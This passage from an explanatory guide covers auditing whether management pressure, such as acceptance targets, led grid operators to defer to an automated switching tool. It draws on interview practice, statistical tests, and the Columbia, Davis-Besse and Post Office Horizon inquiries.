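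| Vendor contracts | Minimum-use clauses, fees per accepted recommendation, and limits on discussing faults | The clause is standard and nobody has ever invoked it |
| Calls from managers | Recorded lines, phone bills and chat messages | The manager was passing on facts or offering help |
| Fear of regulators or politicians | Penalty notices, letters from officials, and briefing notes | The law really did require the action |

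Some of these pressures affect managers first. A manager who told the board that a tool would save $3 million a year has a reason to want operators to accept most of its recommendations, and the operators may see only the resulting target. Auditors should therefore trace a target back to whoever set it and find out what that person promised. They could also compare operators' decisions before and after an organisational change, such as when managers at California ISO took on their oversight role in October 2023.

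A second control room makes that comparison much stronger. Suppose a company uses the same tool in two rooms but sets an acceptance target in only one. Auditors look at recommendations that conflicted with another record, such as a crew's report. In the room with the target, operators checked 30% of these recommendations (60 of 200) in the year before the target and 12% (24 of 200) in the year after. In the other room, the share went from 28% to 27%. A better tool would have affected both rooms, so it can't explain the extra fall of 17 percentage points in the first. The margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the target probably had an effect, although its size is uncertain. The auditors would still need to check that nothing else, such as the manager, changed in the first room that year.

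### Interviews

Auditors should interview operators before managers. The operators' accounts show which messages and meetings to ask the managers about, and a manager who speaks first can shape the inquiry. Auditors should interview each operator separately, without a supervisor or anyone from the tool's team in the room, though a union representative or a trusted colleague can attend. They should begin each interview by explaining how the company may use the answers.

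The auditor should start with open questions, such as "Take me through the shift from when you sat down." A question like "Did you feel under pressure?" is leading, and an operator whose decision blacked out a suburb has a good reason to say yes. If the operator mentions the acceptance target unprompted, that is better evidence that it was on their mind. The auditor can ask about particular messages, targets and calls afterwards.

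Every interviewer should also ask what happened to the last person who overrode the tool. Because the question is about an event, auditors can check the answer against rotas, appraisals and messages. Suppose four operators say that a colleague lost her training duties after halting the tool. All four may have heard this from the same person, so their agreement proves little. If the records show that she gave up those duties a month before the halt, the company didn't punish her for it. But the operators believed that it had, and this belief could have changed their decisions, so the auditors should report it as a finding. If nobody can remember any override, the auditors should find out whether the tool is unusually good or people have stopped questioning it.

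Auditors should then compare each account with the logs. An operator may remember having thirty seconds when the log shows three minutes. People often misjudge time under stress, and clocks can be wrong, so the auditor should show the operator the log and ask again before doubting their honesty.

The auditor should ask managers the same open questions and show them the documents only after they have answered. The auditor should also ask what the managers' own superiors expected of them. A manager who denies pressuring anyone may be sincere, because an operator can worry for months about a remark the manager soon forgot.

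### Did overriding harm anyone's career?

Records covering many operators can show a pattern that no single case could. Suppose 60 operators used a tool for a year. Of the 12 who overrode it, 6 received poor reviews, or 50%. Of the 48 who didn't, 6 received poor reviews, or 12.5%. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the reviews had nothing to do with the overrides. It treats the 12 poor reviews as cards dealt at random among the 60 operators. The chance that exactly *k* of them go to operators who overrode is

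P(k) = C(12, k) × C(48, 12 − k) / C(60, 12)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. Adding the chances for *k* = 6 up to 12 gives a one-sided probability of about 0.009, so luck alone would produce such a result about once in 110 times.

That doesn't make it 99% likely that the company retaliated. Something else may have led to both the overrides and the poor reviews, which statisticians call confounding. Suppose one harsh manager runs the desk that handles storms and wrote all 12 poor reviews. The tool fails during storms, so 10 of the 12 operators who overrode it work at that desk, along with 10 who didn't override it. If 6 operators in each group of 10 got poor reviews, the rate is 60% in both groups. The manager then accounts for the whole difference in reviews between operators who overrode the tool and those who didn't.

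Auditors can correct for this by comparing operators who worked at the same desk before the override. If the company moves people to the harsh manager because they overrode the tool, comparing them with others at the new desk will hide the punishment. Weaker operators may also override needlessly and deserve lower marks. Earlier reviews and simulator results help auditors distinguish poor performance from retaliation.

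The test also misses many real differences. If only 3 of the 12 had received poor reviews, their rate would still be twice that of their colleagues, but the probability of a gap at least that large arising by chance would be about 25%. In a crew of five, even the most extreme result can't rule out chance. If both operators who overrode got poor reviews and none of the other three did, the probability of that happening by chance is still one in ten.

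Companies with small crews can pool results across crews. Suppose ten crews of five each had one operator who overrode the tool and one member who got a poor review. By chance, these would be the same person in about two crews. The probability of this happening in six or more crews by chance is about 0.6%. Comparing operators only with their own crewmates also removes the effect of differences between managers. Auditors should choose which outcome to test beforehand. If they test reviews, night shifts, overtime, training duties and promotions separately, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one false alarm is about 23%.

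Most control rooms will never have enough cases for any of this, so their auditors have to rely on documents and interviews.

### What proved pressure in three inquiries

In February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. In *Report Volume I* (2003), the Columbia Accident Investigation Board examined whether NASA's schedule had affected its managers' judgement. Headquarters wanted to launch Node 2, a section of the International Space Station, on 19 February 2004. When the board asked about undue pressure to meet that date, some upper managers gave a definite "no", while staff described considerable pressure. The board concluded that the "weight of evidence supports the workforce view".

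Documents confirmed the schedule pressure. The shuttle and station managers briefed the head of NASA every month, and typically more than half of their slides covered the number of days to spare before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the launch date. In September 2002, an e-mail announced new dates for several other launches and stated that Node 2's date would not change. By December, programme managers thought Node 2 would most likely launch one or two months late, but they kept the target date.

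It was harder to prove that the schedule affected decisions about foam. In October 2002, foam came off the same part of the fuel tank during another flight. A group that reviewed the photographs recommended classifying this as an anomaly, which NASA would have had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew about as an anomaly, but they gave this one a less serious label and let the deadline for an answer slip until after Columbia's flight.

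Auditors need comparisons like this change in practice, but it is a single decision with more than one plausible cause. Managers had also grown used to foam loss over many safe landings, and they needed the next launch to bring home a station crew nearing its 180-day limit. The board wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. It therefore had strong evidence that managers were under pressure, but weaker evidence that this changed their decision.

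NASA's managers made such decisions over weeks, in meetings that left minutes and slides. An operator's decision may leave only a few clicks and a telephone recording, so a control room has to make a point of saving the kind of evidence that NASA's meetings produced routinely.

In March 2002, staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that boric acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving a thin liner to hold the pressure. According to the *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the regulator had recommended that plants at high risk of cracking inspect certain parts by the end of 2001. The plant's owner, a FirstEnergy company, wanted to wait until the next refuelling shutdown. The NRC began preparing an order to close the plant, then accepted a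 delay until 16 February 2002.

The owner said that waiting would limit workers' exposure to radiation. An auditor has to test innocent explanations like this one. According to the NRC's *2002 Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation Knowledge Management Digest* (2014), investigators found that photographs from 2000 showed large acid deposits on the lid and that the plant had frequently deferred work that could have revealed the damage. In 2006, the company agreed to pay $28 million to defer a criminal prosecution. It admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to persuade the NRC that the plant could safely keep running. A jury later convicted two people and acquitted a third.

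Those false statements are strong evidence that people wanted to keep the plant running, but they don't show whether a manager demanded them or employees guessed what the company wanted. The NRC counted a weak safety culture among the root causes, which is a broader finding than pressure on a particular person. The case also unfolded over years and involved no disputed software, but a grid auditor can still copy the method of comparing a company's statements to its regulator with its own records from the time.

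The British Post Office case comes closest to a dispute with a tool. The Post Office's accounting system, Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, wrongly showed money missing from branches. Rowe reports in *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted. Most were subpostmasters, who ran the branches.

In its first volume, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some senior and more junior employees knew, or should have known, that the system could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". Many witnesses were very reluctant to accept this, much like the managers at NASA. The inquiry could compel testimony and the release of documents, which a company's own auditor cannot do. According to NZ Herald's *Inquiry reveals Post Office scandal drove 13 people to suicide*,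 the inquiry heard 298 witnesses and examined close to 2.3 million pages.

The proof here is the gap between what staff knew about the software and what the institution told its users. A grid auditor can look for the same gap on a small scale by comparing the date the tool's owner learned of a fault with the date the company told operators. If a manager criticised an operator for an override between those dates, the company was defending software it knew was faulty.

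The inquiry's first volume doesn't settle who was at fault, as reported in The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*, and the final report was still unpublished at the end of November 2026. The subpostmasters' position also differed from a grid operator's because Horizon kept accounts and didn't recommend actions, disputes could last for years, and the Post Office both defended the software and prosecuted its users.

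### Blame and the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes what happened to the subpostmasters. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

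System operators can easily become crumple zones, taking the blame for failures they had little control over. Their names are in the log, their voices are on the recording, and the company has stated that they make the final decision. The people who set the acceptance target or chose the display may not appear in the record of the event. But this doesn't excuse every operator. An operator who refused to shed load after two independent sources had confirmed an overload did have real control, and used it badly.

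To divide the findings fairly, auditors can ask the same three questions about each party: what it controlled, what it knew or could easily have found out, and what a competent person in its position would have done. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, which helps answer the first question. In the overloaded-line example, the vendor and the tool's owner control how the software arrives at a recommendation, while the operator controls only whether to accept it.

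Suppose the operator in that example accepts the switching plan after the crew has called, breaker 12 really is open, and customers using 400 megawatts lose power for three hours.

| Party | What it controls | Finding in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The choice, within the time and information available | Accepted the plan two minutes after the crew's call without asking which breaker positions it assumed |
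| Manager | Targets, staffing, and how staff expect the company to treat them | Had asked that morning for 95% acceptance |
| Tool owner | Whether the tool runs, and with what restrictions | Had two earlier reports of wrong breaker positions and left the tool unrestricted |
| Vendor | Design, default settings and warnings to customers | Knew of the same fault at another utility and didn't pass it on |
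| Regulator | The rules and their enforcement | No finding, because nobody had told it about the fault |

Auditors shouldn't turn these findings into percentages of blame. If the shares have to add up to 100, each party can reduce its own only by increasing somebody else's, and the operator usually has the least help in that argument. Several parties can each be fully responsible for their own failure. Either a restriction by the tool's owner or a warning from the vendor might have prevented this blackout.

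The regulator belongs in the table even when the auditors have no power over it. After Davis-Besse, NRC staff who had not previously overseen the plant examined the agency's own part in the failures. They divided the failures among the plant, the nuclear industry and the NRC, which had accepted the industry's view of the cracks without verifying several key assumptions. A company's auditors can send the regulator a similar finding and publish it.

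Anyone the audit criticises should see the draft and have a chance to respond. British public inquiries do this through warning letters, which can take a long time. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (2026) reports that the Horizon inquiry planned its first letters for January 2026 and didn't expect to finish the process before the end of August. A control-room audit involves far fewer people and could give them ten business days to respond.

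### Can auditors always find pressure?

A manager who receives such a finding may object that every organisation has deadlines and budgets, so an auditor who looks for pressure will always find some. The Columbia board is open to this criticism. According to the extracts that Spaceflight Now published, the board suspected early on that NASA's history and culture had contributed to the accident, so it widened its inquiry. Its conviction grew as it worked, perhaps because the evidence was good or perhaps because the board noticed mainly what it expected to see.

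Some evidence suggests that the board could change its mind. Five of the seven known losses of foam from that part of the tank had occurred on Columbia's flights, and the board at first considered faulting NASA for failing to investigate the pattern. It then found that cameras had recorded this part of the tank on 26 of Columbia's 28 missions but on only 14 of Discovery's 30, so the pattern probably reflected differences in camera coverage. That finding concerned only foam, though, and nobody applied an equally clear test to the schedule.

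Auditors can test whether pressure from managers influenced operators' decisions. Before reading any messages, they should write down what they would expect to find if pressure had played no part. They should then search the records behind decisions that went well as thoroughly as those behind decisions that went badly. If managers' messages about accepting recommendations were as common before the bad recommendations that operators rejected as before the bad ones they accepted, the messages don't explain the difference.

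This comparison will miss the effect of a target that applies to everybody all the time, because the target is present for good and bad decisions alike, even if it makes all of them slightly worse. Auditors then need to compare with decisions made before the target existed, or in another control room without one. If they can do neither, they should report that the pressure was present but that they could not measure its effect.

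The standard must also allow auditors to find no evidence that pressure affected a decision. Suppose an operator accepted a bad recommendation at a company with a target for high acceptance. The operator had rejected two others on the same shift, and the manager hadn't reacted to either rejection. The last person to halt the tool was promoted four months later. Operators checked doubtful advice as often as they had before the target, and when asked open questions, this operator talked only about a confusing display. Nothing suggests that the target changed this decision, so the auditors should write "not established" and recommend a better display.

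The same standard gives mixed results for the three inquiries. It would support the finding of schedule pressure at NASA and a more cautious finding about the foam. At Davis-Besse, the evidence of deception is much stronger than the evidence of who wanted it. The Horizon inquiry has established what Post Office staff knew or should have known, but any findings on why they stayed silent will have to wait for the final report.

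### Findings that force a change

An audit can correctly identify the pressure on operators and managers and still change nothing. Each finding therefore needs a named owner, a date, and a measure of whether the change worked. Suppose the auditors of the example blackout establish that the acceptance target reduced checking, and deliver their report on 1 March 2027.

| Change | Owner | Date | How to tell whether it worked |
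|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the acceptance target and tell operators in writing | Chief operating officer | 5 March | Operators again check about 30% of contradicted recommendations |
| Restrict the switching tool until breaker positions are reliable | Head of reliability | 5 March | No operator accepts a plan without confirming the positions |
| Add crew reports that contradict the tool to simulator drills | Training manager | 31 March | The missed-error rate falls |
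| Require the vendor to report faults found at other customers within five days | Head of procurement | 30 April | The contract contains the clause, and warnings arrive |
| Interview operators again about what happens to people who override | Outside auditor | 1 September | Operators can name someone who overrode and came to no harm |

The board may reject a recommendation, but it should have to give its reasons in writing by a fixed date. The Horizon inquiry required written responses to its first volume by 10 October 2025, and the Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) accepted that demand. Somebody also has to track whether changes follow, because a written reply doesn't guarantee them. The Cabinet Office's *Post Office (Horizon) Inquiry* (2026) page has offered a public dashboard of the recommendations since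 March 2026, about eight months after the volume appeared.

An outsider is the best person to check progress. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*, senior managers endorsed all but two of the task force's 51 recommendations in November 2002. GAO (2004), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the status of each recommendation as of March 2004. The NRC reviewed 20 independent assessments of the Davis-Besse plant and was not satisfied until 2009 that the owner had fixed its organisational problems.

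A grid company can withdraw a target in a week, but its operators may take years to believe that overriding is safe. The September interviews should therefore take place every year until the answers change. If an owner misses a deadline, the restriction on the tool should stay in force, so that the delay burdens the people who want the tool back rather than the operators who have to work with it.
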